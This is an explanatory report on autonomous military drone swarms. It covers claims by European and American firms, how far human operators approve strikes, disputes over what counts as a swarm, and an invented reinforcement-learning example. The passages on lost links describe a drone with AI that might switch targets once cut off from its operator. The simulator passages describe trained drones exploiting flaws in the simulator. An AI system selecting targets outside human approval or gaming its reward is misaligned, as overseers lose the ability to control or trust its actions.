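# European defence firms and autonomous AI drone swarms

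## The August 2026 report and what counts as a drone swarm

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide a task among themselves. The drones may be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. Armed forces want swarms for searching large areas, for strikes, and for saturation, which means sending more attackers at once than a defence can engage. Some writers use the word more loosely, for any group of drones that one person, the operator, tasks and supervises. Much of what companies and newspapers claim about swarms is true in this looser sense but unproven for drones that share information and divide a task among themselves.

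Interest in swarms comes from two weaknesses of ordinary drones. Most small military drones need a pilot each, so the number of trained pilots limits how many can fly at once. They also depend on a radio link, which jamming (blocking radio or satellite signals) cuts. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* presents AI-powered swarms as a way around the jamming that drone pilots face in Ukraine.

### The report and its source

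On 10 August 2026 the Russian state news site Vesti published a short item on an article in the London newspaper The Times. In it, *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием*, Карпенко (2026) wrote that at least six European defence companies had successfully tested swarm control that lets one person operate 18 drones at once. Карпенко also wrote that American military contractors had already shown autonomous networks of more than 100 aircraft, and that the Pentagon was working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500.

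This account of the Times article comes from Vesti, which belongs to the state broadcaster VGTRK, and is only a few paragraphs long. Karpenko named none of the six companies and gave no place, date or measured result for any test. The wording does not make clear whether each company reached 18 drones or only the best of them did. It is also unclear whether "tested" refers to a staged demonstration or a trial with measured results. Airbus, Helsing and Thales have published accounts of their swarm work, but the Vesti item does not link any of them to the six.

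The headline translates roughly as "Swarms of autonomous drones with AI could soon become a mass weapon", but the phrase "mass weapon" doesn't appear in the text below it. Russian has a separate fixed term for weapons of mass destruction, so the phrase most naturally means a weapon in mass use. A second line, which Vesti attributes to The Times, makes the milder claim that autonomous swarms may change the course of fighting.

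The largest figure in the item, 10,000 drones, is 20 times the largest American figure and more than 500 times the European one. It comes from a forecast by Marcel "Otto" Yon, the head of the German company Autonomous Teaming. Yon expected that the next stage could be formations of thousands of drones acting on land, in the air and at sea at once. If it came to 10,000 drones acting fully autonomously, he said, that would be a completely new kind of combat capability. He gave no date and spoke of that number only hypothetically. Jens Römer, technical director of the German security agency Zitis, added that existing air defences would hardly cope with attacks on such a scale. Karpenko described none of Autonomous Teaming's products, so readers cannot judge whether Yon has a commercial interest in large swarms.

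### The American figures

American and British sources support the figure of 100, but the demonstration they describe took place about ten years ago. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary for a British defence think tank, the analyst Robert Tollast describes how an F-18 fighter released 100 Perdix drones, which are small fixed-wing aircraft, in flight in late 2016. The trade site GovConWire reported on what is evidently the same event, at China Lake in California, and credited the drones with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", the ability of a group to reorganise when it loses members. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later spent four years on swarms of air and ground robots for small infantry units. Its *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) records the last of the programme's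 six field experiments, at Fort Campbell in Tennessee. The contractors in the Times article may well have shown something more capable than Perdix, but Карпенко's single sentence on them doesn't give enough detail to tell.

The figure of 500 closely matches one in an American document. Trevithick (2026), in *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA*, reported on a request for information that DARPA first issued in April 2026 and updated in May. It asked companies for ideas about "autonomous constellations" of up to 500 drones, which a container would launch, recover, recharge and relaunch for days without human help. The phrase "swarm of swarms" does not occur in the passages that Trevithick quotes, so the link to the Vesti item is an inference from the number and the timing. If the link is right, the Pentagon's 500-drone swarm was at that point a request for ideas from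 industry. The project had no public name, and Trevithick considered it uncertain whether an operational system would follow.

The Pentagon set out to test far smaller swarms in the same months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) covers Swarm Forge, a programme meant to deliver swarms ready for military units within 90 days. Companies that wanted to take part in its first field event, planned for 22 to 26 June 2026, had to fly at least four drones at the same time. Officials wrote in the solicitation that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for massed, coordinated, low-cost robots. The solicitation came some weeks after an exercise at Camp Blanding in Florida that the military described as the first swarm strike with live weapons on American soil. Competitors could bring more than four drones, but the required minimum was far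 below the 500 the Pentagon hoped for.

In a parallel American effort, the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million in January 2026 for software that would let troops direct groups of drones from different makers. Defense One (2026) quoted Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, as saying the aim is for a commander to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's 19 November announcement that the work had moved forward. The announcement describes one operator commanding a mixed fleet, which is a swarm in the loose sense.

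### From one pilot per drone to a group that shares out its work

Ordinarily, one trained person flies one drone, steering it, controlling its camera or weapon and watching the flight screen. Airbus (2026) says this work demands constant and complete attention. Thales' *AI-Driven Swarm Control*, a company page for a competing product, starts from the same problem, and the British arm of the software firm Applied Intuition told Janes, a defence publisher, that it aimed to move from "one controller to one drone" to "one to many". All three companies sell products meant to solve this problem, but the problem is real. The British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators, according to the RUSI commentary, and each operator in Ukraine also relies on drivers, signallers, engineers and people who assemble the bombs.

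Drones in a pre-programmed formation fly without pilots but do not cooperate. In a drone light show, a computer fixes every drone's path before take-off. The drones don't need to know what their neighbours have found, because they are not searching for anything. The Chinese company DAMODA sells a container that can launch, recover and recharge thousands of such drones, but Trevithick notes that their routines are scripted in advance and stay close to the launch point. The number of drones in the air is therefore a poor guide to whether they form a swarm. *Від весільного дрона до рою* ("From the wedding drone to the swarm"), published by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in 2026, makes the same point, arguing that the drones' ability to work together is what matters.

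With one operator and many drones, a person gives an order to the group and software turns it into instructions for each machine. A central computer may do this, or the other drones may follow a leader. The history in the RUSI commentary shows how slowly the arrangement became practical:

- In 2006 experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took weeks to plan. A computer on the ground fed data to a small number of drones, which cooperated in part to keep an area under watch.
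- A study of 2007 predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems.
- In 2015 researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station.
- Today one operator can control about 100.

Tollast attributes the change mainly to computing power. The early drones could not process much data on board, so the ground station had to process it for them. Around 2015, faster software for recognising objects in images appeared, along with chips small enough to run it on a light drone. A drone that can interpret its own camera images needs fewer instructions, so its operator can also attend to other drones.

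The last step is for the drones to divide tasks among themselves. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Emma Bates and S. Ryan Quick, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined battle in which each side has 500 drones. On the Blue side, one operator directs all 500 in scripted formations, and each drone avoids collisions and attacks a nearby enemy. The Red drones use short-range links with one another to compare what they see and assign one target to each drone, and they continue to do so when jamming has cut them off from headquarters.

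If 500 drones agree on a list that assigns each one a different target, they can cover 500 targets without any two attacking the same one. If each drone instead chose a target at random, without consulting the others, the chance that a given target would be missed by all of them is (499/500)^500, or about 37 percent. About 184 targets would have no attacker, while others would have two or more. Real drones do not choose at random, and drones that all prefer the nearest enemy could do better or worse than this, depending on where the targets are.

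Agreement of this kind is a problem in distributed computing, the study of how to make many machines act as one system. Each drone holds a copy of a shared picture of where the drones are, what they have found and which drone is dealing with it. At intervals the drones compare their copies, correct any differences and jointly decide on the next move. The method has to allow for drones that crash and messages that never arrive. Bates and Quick point out that large data centres already work this way over cables. Doing so over wireless links between moving aircraft is harder, and Bates and Quick concede that central control is easier to extend to large numbers of drones. However, central control makes the whole group depend on one machine or one link. They also argue that better AI on each drone would not be enough, since 500 clever drones with 500 different pictures of the battlefield would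 still get in each other's way.

### The person's part in a strike

How drones coordinate and who decides on an attack are separate matters. A tightly coordinated swarm can wait for permission, and a single drone can attack without it. Target recognition is the work of software that finds and classifies objects in camera images. Target selection is the decision about which of those objects to attack. A person can take part in that decision in several ways:

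- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force.
- With a human on the loop, the machine may act unless a supervising person stops it.
- With no human in either position, the machine selects and attacks by itself. Writers often call this full autonomy, though companies also use "autonomous" for drones that merely fly without a pilot.

Two tests from 2026 show that these definitions are open to interpretation. In one, British companies flew eight quadcopters in Wales against targets that stood in for an armoured column. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which relies on The Telegraph, reports that two drones scouted ahead, the others tracked the targets, and a person then authorised the swarm to carry out a simulated bombing. Software found the targets and a human approved the attack, so there was a human in the loop. It is less clear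 whether one permission for the whole group counts as approval of "each use of force". That depends on whether the person looked at every target or only saw that the swarm had found some.

At a farm in Maryland, the software company Auterion gave the operator a larger part in choosing the target. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an eyewitness report by Katrina Manson, describes an operator who looked at a tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five spots on it and pressed one button. Five drones with chalk charges then flew the last 200 metres on their own and struck the tank one after another. Only this final approach was autonomous. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, had told The National (2026) in February that the technology was meant to work this way, with a human deciding what to hit and the drone still hitting it if a jammer breaks the video link.

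The same jammer can also prevent the operator from calling off an attack. A human on the loop is a safeguard only while they can see what the drone sees and send it an order to stop. One commentator told Forces News that a drone with AI could in theory switch to a more attractive target once its controller had lost contact, which might be a good opportunity or "a catastrophe". Whether it could do so depends on its software. A drone that locks on to marked pixels has far less freedom than one that is given a list of target types and allowed to search for them.

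Large numbers of drones also make human approval harder. If a person took ten seconds to approve each strike, 18 drones would take three minutes and 500 would take about 83 minutes. Drones meant to saturate a defence have to arrive at roughly the same time, so an operator of hundreds would have to approve targets in batches, approve them well in advance, or leave the choice to the machines. According to DefenseScoop, officials asked in the Swarm Forge solicitation for both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command", and wanted the swarm to keep working despite jamming.

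### The dispute over the word

Tollast uses the loose definition for practical reasons. The RUSI commentary defines a swarm as software and hardware that let a single operator control several platforms on land, at sea or in the air, and gives "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" as the more exact label for present technology. Tollast accepts that the term also has a technical sense, a group of drones that reacts collectively to new situations, but argues that concentrating on it means missing gains available now. A single team could plan a long-range salvo of dozens of fixed-wing drones in less time. Ground vehicles or unmanned boats could carry small drones forward and release them in groups. Even simple software could make a salvo change its route when it meets jamming.

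Bates and Quick count none of these as a swarm, because they think a swarm must adapt as one system, with no central controller or designated leader. "One hundred drones operated by a single person? Not swarming", they write, and they also exclude leader-and-follower formations and light shows. After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, they had seen no evidence of such a swarm anywhere.

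There are some reasons to give that verdict less weight. It dates from August 2025, before the tests of 2026, and the interviews behind it mainly concerned the American defence sector. Bates also runs a start-up, Cachai, that licenses the kind of distributed software the article urges the Pentagon to specify in its contracts. And the claims for the China Lake demonstration, which include collective decisions and self-healing, closely match the strict definition. Either the official description was generous or the definition is meant to be stricter than its wording suggests, and a list of attractive properties is not enough to decide which. The article's technical distinction still holds, because a group that fails when it loses its ground station differs from one that carries on, whatever the two are called.

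Other definitions fall in between. *Europe's tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025), a press release from the German defence company Helsing, uses "swarm" for drones that communicate and synchronise with each other during a mission. This excludes light shows and drones that each take orders separately from the same person. It would include a group with a leader, which Bates and Quick would exclude.

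The definition of a swarm affects the answers to factual questions, such as whether anyone has used one in war. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, argue that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems and that NATO must quickly follow. Tollast finds no swarm use on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Malloy Aeronautics, a manufacturer that has reason to be optimistic, is even more pessimistic, conceding in *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) that swarms are "a long way from being deployed in reality". Part of this disagreement is about scale, and part would disappear if each author specified which kind of group they meant.

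The definition also affects what governments buy. A defence ministry that asks for "a swarm" expecting Red may receive Blue from a supplier that has still met the contract. Bates and Quick blame this confusion for the weak demand for distributed software. Tollast worries about the opposite error, that Britain will put off buying useful equipment while it waits for something better. Both can be right, and a contract can avoid both mistakes by stating what the drones must still be able to do after the operator's link fails or a third of them are lost.

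The strict sense of "swarm" also has a drawback that its advocates overlook. Bates and Quick value the Red swarm's ability to keep choosing and assigning targets while cut off from its commanders, but no person can approve or stop an attack during that time. Buyers who want both that resilience and a human in the loop have to decide which takes priority when the link fails. They could have the drones hold fire, attack only targets already approved by a person, or continue on their own.

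The reported figure of 18 drones per operator for the six unnamed European companies would therefore easily meet Tollast's definition of a swarm, but not Bates and Quick's. A count of drones measures how much work the software takes off one person. It does not show whether the drones shared what they saw, whether they redistributed the task when one dropped out, or who chose the target.

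## Airbus and Quantum Systems: swarm control learned in simulation

In July 2023 the Planning Office of the German armed forces hired three companies to work out what kinds of AI a swarm of small reconnaissance drones would need. The study was called KITU 2, from the German for "artificial intelligence for tactical unmanned aircraft". Airbus Defence and Space led the study and worked with Quantum Systems, a drone maker based near Munich, and Spleenlab, a software company. Their public accounts cover how they trained the swarm's software and show how much work they left for later.

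According to Quantum Systems' contract announcement (2023), Airbus contributed swarming algorithms, simulators and experimental hardware. Quantum Systems contributed the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, flies on fixed wings and can stay up for three hours. It converts into a multicopter, the Scorpion, so one product could supply a swarm of both types. Spleenlab worked on object recognition and on navigation when communications fail. The Defence Ministry funded the work with two larger programmes in mind: the Main Ground Combat System, a Franco-German project to extend what battle tanks can do, and the Future Combat Air System, which is to combine new fighters with unmanned aircraft. Both would require a small crew to direct several drones.

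### What flew, and what the companies measured

Quantum Systems announced in *swarming technology*, a press release of 4 June 2024, that seven Vector and Scorpion drones had flown as a swarm for the first time. The closing presentation, which drew most of the attention, followed in early August at the Airbus Drone Center near Manching in Bavaria. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Airbus and Quantum Systems Make Progress in Autonomous Swarm Technology*, two multi-purpose drones from Airbus flew there alongside the Vectors and Scorpions. Kyiv Post reported four types of drone in all.

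The drones carried out joint reconnaissance and target acquisition, which means finding a target and fixing its position. Software merged their data into one picture inside Fortion Joint C2, an Airbus product of the kind known as command-and-control software, through which a headquarters sees the situation and gives orders. The companies published no measurements from any of this. Their claims divide as follows:

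| Claim | What the companies reported |
|---|---|
| Seven drones in the air together | Shown in flight by June 2024 |
| Joint reconnaissance and target acquisition | Shown in flight, with no figures for area searched or targets missed |
| One merged picture for the headquarters | Shown in flight in August 2024 |
| Missions without satellite navigation | Shown by Vector drones, with no figures for position error |
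| Coping with radio interference | A stated purpose of the AI, with no test result |
| Coping with the loss of a drone | A stated purpose of the AI, with no test result |
| Large swarms under a few operators | Claimed, with no number of operators |
| Better results than manual control | Left to later research |

The two entries on radio refer to different kinds of jamming. Jamming a drone's satellite receiver interferes with its ability to determine its position, while jamming its data link stops it from receiving orders or sharing what it has found with the other drones. Vectors that navigate by camera could keep flying without satellite signals but still be unable to coordinate if their data links were jammed. A swarm depends far more on those links than a single drone does.

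In the longer version of the August release, which MundoGEO printed, the companies presented the AI's control of a mixed swarm as a first. That can only be true in a narrow sense, given similar claims for the Perdix drones eight years earlier. In June, Florian Seibel, the head of Quantum Systems, suggested a more useful test: whether the drones can coordinate while flying different missions at the same time.

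The releases say that a small number of operators can control a large swarm, but not how many people ran these seven drones or what those people did during the flights. The missions described were all reconnaissance, so no one had to approve an attack.

### Learning by trial and error

According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the companies trained the swarm's "mission AI" by deep reinforcement learning in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. "Deep" means that a neural network, a program with a large number of adjustable values, chooses the actions. For a swarm, the process runs roughly like this:

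1. Engineers build a simulator with virtual drones, terrain and objects to find.
2. At each step the network receives what a drone would know, such as its own position, the ground already searched and the last reported positions of its neighbours.
3. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the simulator carries out the one drawn.
4. The simulator pays a reward, positive or negative.
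5. After many steps, a training program adjusts the network so that actions followed by a better total than usual become more likely.
6. The cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Engineers then fix the network's values and load it onto real aircraft.

The total in step 5 is usually a weighted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. The invented example below sets γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and is much smaller than anything KITU 2 would have used.

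In a simple example, a strip of ground is divided into nine squares, numbered 1 to 9. Two drones start over square 5, which counts as already seen, and each moves one square left or right at every step. The pair earns 1 point for every square seen for the first time. It loses half a point for every overlap, which happens when a drone enters a square already seen or when both enter the same new square together.

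If both drones go left, they see one new square per step and overlap every time, so they earn half a point per step, or 2 points over four steps. If they go in opposite directions, they earn 2 points per step, or 8 over four steps. Untrained drones that choose at random go the same way half the time, so they earn an average of 1.25 points on the first step.

Suppose early training happens to make drone A go left 60 percent of the time. If drone B goes left, the pair earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 points on average. If B goes right, the pair earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4. The training program therefore makes B more likely to go right, which makes left a better choice for A. After enough repetitions the drones reliably split up, although no programmer wrote a rule telling them to.

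The same example shows two difficulties specific to groups. The first is that engineers often give every drone a copy of the same network, because this takes less computation to train and lets any drone replace another. But two identical networks with identical inputs produce identical probabilities, so on the first step the drones can do no better than choose at random with equal odds, which averages 1.25 points. The network needs an input that differs between the drones, such as an identity number or a message from the neighbour.

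Losing a drone can also cause difficulty. Suppose the drones can fly for longer and hover for zero points. The right-hand drone crashes after seeing squares 6 and 7, and the left-hand drone carries on to square 1. To reach squares 8 and 9, it would have to cross six squares already seen, losing 3 points to gain 2. It scores best by hovering at square 1 and leaving two squares unsearched. The training has worked as designed, but the commander gets an incomplete search. If the crash had come one square earlier, the surviving drone would have made the trip, because it would have lost 2.5 points and gained 3. To fix the problem, the engineers would have to reduce the penalty, or cancel it once a drone is missing, and train again.

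The surviving drone also has to detect that its partner has crashed, but the only sign it has is radio silence, which jamming also causes. If it treats jamming as a crash, both drones search the same ground, and if it treats a crash as jamming, the partner's remaining area is left unsearched. The KITU 2 partners listed both radio interference and the failure of individual drones as problems their AI should withstand, but the two require different responses.

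Engineers can write the rules for dividing up work by hand, for instance by having drones bid for tasks. Such rules are easier to inspect than learned behaviour. Learning becomes attractive when a swarm mixes aircraft with different speeds, cameras and endurance, because there are soon too many situations for a programmer to anticipate.

### From the simulator to the air

A network trained in a simulator may learn the wrong thing wherever the simulation differs from the real world. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the gap between simulation and reality.

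A simple simulator, for example, gives each drone its exact position. A real drone without satellite navigation has to estimate its position from camera images and motion sensors, and small errors add up. If the error grows by 1 percent of the distance flown and the search squares are 100 metres wide, the drone's estimate could be off by a whole square after 10 kilometres. The drone would then report one square as searched when its camera had covered the one beside it. Because the drones share a map, the others would skip the unsearched square, so one drone's error would affect the whole swarm's search.

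Delays cause similar problems. If position reports arrive two seconds late and the drones fly at 20 metres per second, each neighbour is 40 metres from its reported position. A network trained with instant messages has not been trained to allow for that error. Because each drone reacts to the others, one late or mistaken move changes the inputs of the whole group, which can push it into situations that never came up in training.

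Training can also teach drones to rely on the simulator's mistakes. If simulated cameras recognise every vehicle from any height, the drones will learn to fly high, because a high camera covers more ground and earns more points. Outdoors, they would cover the ground quickly but miss most of the vehicles on it, and their high scores in the simulator would not reveal the problem.

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and real flight in several ways. They can measure the real aircraft and correct the simulator to match. They can vary the wind, camera errors and message delays from run to run, and remove drones at random, so that the network learns to cope with a range of conditions. They can also keep collision avoidance in a separate, conventional program that can override the network. Each method has drawbacks. For example, a network trained for every kind of weather may be overcautious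 on a calm day, and random variation covers only the faults that engineers thought to include.

Field tests are therefore necessary, but a few successful flights are weak evidence that a swarm is reliable. A swarm that fails on one flight in four will still complete three flights in a row without failure about 42 percent of the time. To estimate how often a swarm fails, testers need many flights under recorded conditions, including some in which they jam links and remove drones from the group.

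A more basic uncertainty about KITU 2 is whether the learned behaviour flew at all. In their releases, the companies describe an AI that was trained in simulation and controlled the swarm, but they leave it to later projects to find out how behaviour learned in simulation can be built into real drones. The trained network may have controlled the seven drones, with the remaining work concerning production aircraft. Alternatively, the drones may have flown on Airbus's existing swarming algorithms while the learned tactics stayed in the simulator. The second explanation fits the statement about future work better, and nothing the companies published rules it out. KITU 2 is good evidence that seven drones of several types could fly and share data in one system, but it only weakly supports the claim that a swarm can use tactics learned in simulation in the field.

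### Airbus: Mindshare and the Primoco flights

Airbus's next public step came in October 2024, when two aircraft from the Czech manufacturer Primoco flew a joint surveillance mission at Písek in the Czech Republic. They ran on Mindshare, Airbus's mission autonomy software, which plans and carries out a task without step-by-step piloting. The aircraft exchanged data and looked for threats together, while people supervised but did not steer.

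The test also included an application from Helsing. Airbus' product page *Autonomy meets intelligent teamwork* mentions another firm's target recognition software in the same flights, probably Helsing's. If so, one company's software directed the drones and the other's recognised targets. This makes either part easier to replace, but the way the two products interact could cause a failure even when each works as its maker intended.

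Airbus seems to use the names Mindshare and "MARS Autonomy" for much the same software. It has called Mindshare the "brain" of its system and MARS, its onboard computing architecture, the "body". It sells Mindshare separately but also plans to build it into MARS. On the product page, however, Airbus describes the Czech flights as a demonstration of "MARS Autonomy", the name it also used for the software on two Primoco drones at the ILA Berlin Air Show in 2026.

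At a trade show demonstration in Berlin, the drones flew two missions. In one, they took on different roles, first detection and then identification. In the other, they shared a surveillance task to finish it faster. Two aircraft can at best halve the time one would need, and Airbus published no times. Airbus concluded that the flight "proves that this technology is ready for the field", although it reported no jamming, no lost aircraft and no opponent. It planned a first operational deployment on Primoco's One 150 drone for 2026.

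The operator sets the task. Thomas Schmitt, who manages the programme at Airbus, gave the example of finding all surface-to-air missile systems in a defined area and supplying their coordinates and a video. The software then divides the work, plans the routes and changes the plan as the mission develops. According to Schmitt, the software handles routine matters by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. For critical decisions, it only makes proposals, which the operator must authorise.

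Both Berlin missions were limited to surveillance, so the audience did not see anyone authorise an attack. Airbus says the system can expand to roles such as "engagement", where routine decisions are harder to distinguish from critical ones. Choosing which of two suspected missile launchers to film first is routine on a surveillance flight, but in a strike it determines which launcher the operator sees first and is asked to approve as a target. The software may therefore settle most of the order even if the operator keeps the final say over target selection.

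Schmitt compared the drones to a football team whose players know the goal and need no instructions for each step, but also said that "one single brain" controls them all. Of these two designs, only the first would keep working after the loss of any one aircraft. Airbus also uses the term "distributed intelligence", which suggests that each drone carries a copy of the software and that the copies stay synchronised. That would be closer to the strict definition of a swarm used by Bates and Quick. Switching off one of the drones, or the link between them, would have shown which description is right.

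Airbus connected a larger group in Finland in 2022, with up to ten aircraft, including Do-DT25 drones and a helicopter. The product page lists "fighter jets" among them in one passage and Learjets in another, so the Learjets, which are business jets, may have stood in for fighters. Airbus wants to put the MARS system on the U740 Valkyrie, an unmanned combat aircraft, by 2029 and have the aircraft fly alongside the Eurofighter.

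None of these descriptions mentions reinforcement learning. Airbus calls MARS Autonomy "AI-enriched", but conventional planning software can also allocate tasks, plan routes and avoid collisions. It is therefore unknown whether the Primoco drones used any tactics learned in KITU 2.

### Quantum Systems: one operator on land, in the air and at sea

In June 2025, Quantum Systems began selling MOSAIC UXS, software for controlling many kinds of machine. According to Mönch's *Quantum Systems launches MOSAIC UXS*, the company's sales chief, Martin Karkour, promised that one operator could control aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at the same time, including those of other manufacturers. The company's brochure says the software builds a three-dimensional digital copy of the area and turns a person's objectives into commands for the machines (Quantum Systems, 2025). Soldiers at the front can use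 it on a smartphone, and command centres can use it on several screens. Airbus remained close to the company and co-led an investment round in July 2026, according to sUAS News' *Quantum Systems Raises $1.2Bn Series D to Accelerate Multi-Domain Autonomy* (2026).

Quantum Systems also expanded its range of vehicles. In July 2026 it showed the Reliant at the Hohenfels training area in Bavaria. *Neue Drohne überwacht bis zu zehn Stunden ununterbrochen* (2026) describes it as a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically and can operate for more than ten hours. On 14 September the company launched two sea vehicles in Portugal alongside a large NATO exercise. The exercise was probably REPMUS, which ran at Tróia from 31 August to 25 September, according to Beyond Vision's *REPMUS 2026*.

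Naval News' *Seavex and Subvex* (2026) carries the company's announcement. Seavex is an unmanned boat with radar and cameras that can stay at sea for up to two months, launch and recover flying drones, and recharge underwater ones. Subvex is an underwater vehicle for depths of up to 6,000 metres that can move for four days or lie on the seabed and listen for weeks. Both connect to MOSAIC UXS.

The claim about one operator and many drones comes from the press coverage. On the morning of 23 September, Euronews' *Quantum Systems leva a guerra dos drones para o mar* (2026) presented the launch as two new vehicles for watching the sea and protecting infrastructure. That afternoon, the Russian edition of Euronews ran the story under the headline "One operator – dozens of drones" (in translation). The Russian word translated as "dozens" literally means "tens", so the headline implies at least 20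 drones, slightly more than the 18 in the Vesti report. The company's announcement contains no such number, illustrates both vehicles with computer-generated pictures, and describes the sea trials as still to come. The headline is better read as a description of the software's purpose than as a count of vehicles that one person controlled in Portugal.

Even if one person did run dozens of machines at sea, that would not be comparable to running dozens of attack drones, because the number an operator can supervise depends on how often each one needs attention. One person could in principle look after 30 patrol boats if each needed two minutes of attention an hour, provided their requests never coincided, but only three attack drones if each needed one minute in every three. The operator's job in Portugal, as Dirk Zademack of Quantum Systems described it, was more like supervising the patrol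 boats, since the vehicles keep watch and the software compiles their information for a person to read. The announcement mentions defence against drones as a task for Seavex, but describes only sensors for it, not a weapon.

In October the company tried again on land. According to hartpunkt's *Industrievorführung Forward Edge 2026* (2026), Quantum Systems said it had successfully completed an exercise across several domains with industrial partners at a military training area in central Germany.

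Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE wrote in *NIMBUS*, an undated outline of a study on a user interface for the German armed forces, that operators still mostly run unmanned systems from separate control stations with very different screens. They added that a consistent interface for running several systems at once on land, at sea and in the air "does not yet exist". This contradicts what Quantum Systems promises for MOSAIC UXS, unless the outline is older than the product or the researchers set a stricter standard for "consistent". Fraunhofer also has a reason to stress the gap, since its study aims to fill it. Still, a company can sell software that connects to every vehicle well before soldiers can use it to supervise them all.

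## Auterion: one swarm from several manufacturers' drones

Auterion puts its software inside other companies' machines, whereas Quantum Systems markets MOSAIC UXS as software that can command them. Drone makers install a small computer called Skynode, which runs the operating system AuterionOS, and an application named Nemyx links the drones into a swarm. Quantum Systems appears on an older list of Auterion's customers published by the Dronecode Foundation, a body for open-source drone software.

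### The Munich demonstration

In December 2025 Auterion flew a swarm of ten drones for government customers in Munich. Eight were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot normally steers using video from the onboard camera, often for a single strike. The other two were fixed-wing drones with a longer range. Auterion (2025) described a complete sequence in which the swarm found targets, fixed their positions and struck them at coordinated times.

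Rozouvan reported for Janes (*Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*) that three manufacturers supplied the drones. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, named only DeltaQuad of the Netherlands and described the others as a German company and a Ukrainian one. He said that all the FPV drones carried payloads but did not say whether the payloads were live.

The details of the targets are less certain. Militarnyi's *Nemyx System Tested in Germany* gives the company's account that the drones hit two model tanks simultaneously. Army Recognition's *Auterion’s AI-Guided Swarm Drone Strike Test Signals the Future Battlefield* describes footage of several FPV drones striking one inflatable tank in a snowy field in quick succession. Auterion's December announcement doesn't mention tanks, but its launch announcement for Nemyx three months earlier describes a strike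 on "two separate tank targets", so the press may have merged two events. It is plausible that the Munich test used two mock tanks, but the published accounts all rely on Auterion, and none gives the number of misses, the distance flown or any attempt at jamming.

Auterion called the December event the "world's first" swarm strike with drones from several manufacturers. That claim is hard to accept as worded, because Auterion (2025) had already presented a video of a strike by such a swarm in its September launch announcement. The December event could still have been the first to combine FPV and fixed-wing drones, or the first with three manufacturers. Auterion made both of these narrower claims, but they are hard to check because armed forces and their suppliers don't publish every test. Airbus and Quantum Systems had flown a swarm of drones from two manufacturers in 2024, but only for reconnaissance.

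### What the operators decided

Auterion wrote that "human operators" guided the Munich swarm. The plural matters, because it means the event is no evidence that one person can run ten drones. Other tests of the company's software give a clearer view of the division of work:

| Test | Drones | The person's part | The software's part | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, November 2025 | At least 20 small quadcopters | Marked four vehicles in the video | Flew drones to the marked vehicles | A US Army photograph of the preparations |
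| Munich, December 2025 | Eight FPV and two fixed-wing | "Guided" the swarm | Coordination and the final approach by camera | None |
| Florida, January 2026 | Three with live warheads | Assigned objectives and authorised the strikes | Navigation, formation, avoiding collisions and the final approach | US service members watched, according to Auterion |
| Maryland, 2026 | Five with chalk charges | Marked five spots on one tank | The last 200 metres | A Bloomberg reporter's eyewitness account |

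In the Florida test, which Auterion (2026) also announced as a global first, one operator attacked three separate targets at once. The Hawaii swarm was the largest, with 20 drones compared with 18 in the Vesti report, but the published accounts do not establish that one person controlled them all. Janes printed the Army's photograph of an Auterion employee preparing the drones, so company staff did at least some of the work. Meier told Rozouvan that the design could support hundreds of drones, but this describes the software's architecture, and no test has come near that number.

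It is also unclear how much of the coordination the drones did themselves. Auterion's product page, *Introducing Nemyx*, lists drone-to-drone communication as a feature. Simultaneous hits do not prove that the drones used it to divide up the work, since a central computer could also have timed the hits. None of the accounts describes a drone taking over from one that had dropped out, which would be better evidence of a swarm in the strict sense.

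### What a shared operating system does

A drone's software often works only with its maker's own control station. To connect six types of drone to four command systems one pair at a time, engineers would have to write 24 translators. With a common language, they would need ten, one for each product, and a seventh type of drone would add one more instead of four.

The common language consists of messages in an agreed format, which every drone uses to report its position, speed, remaining battery and current task, and to receive orders. Much of this format is already public. The Dronecode Foundation says more than a million vehicles have used MAVLink, a civilian message standard. The foundation has also started a military version, MAVLink-M, which so far mainly covers the control of payloads such as cameras. At one of the foundation's events, competing manufacturers connected their drones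 in less than 48 hours.

Messages in one format make a common map possible. In Munich, Nemyx sent live video and mission data to ATAK, a map application that soldiers use on phones and tablets, and to other command systems in a standard format. Matching the drones' reports is harder than drawing the map. If two drones report a tank at points 20 metres apart, the software has to work out whether there are two tanks or one tank and a position error. A mistake either wastes drones or leaves a tank unattacked.

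Nemyx is an application that runs on AuterionOS, so a new type of drone can join the swarm through a software update. The drone's manufacturer must already have installed AuterionOS and suitable hardware, such as a radio, which an update can't add, although Auterion advertises swarming for drones "from any manufacturer". Engineers also have to enter the new drone's speed, turning radius and flight time in the planning software, or it will assign the drone tasks it can't carry out.

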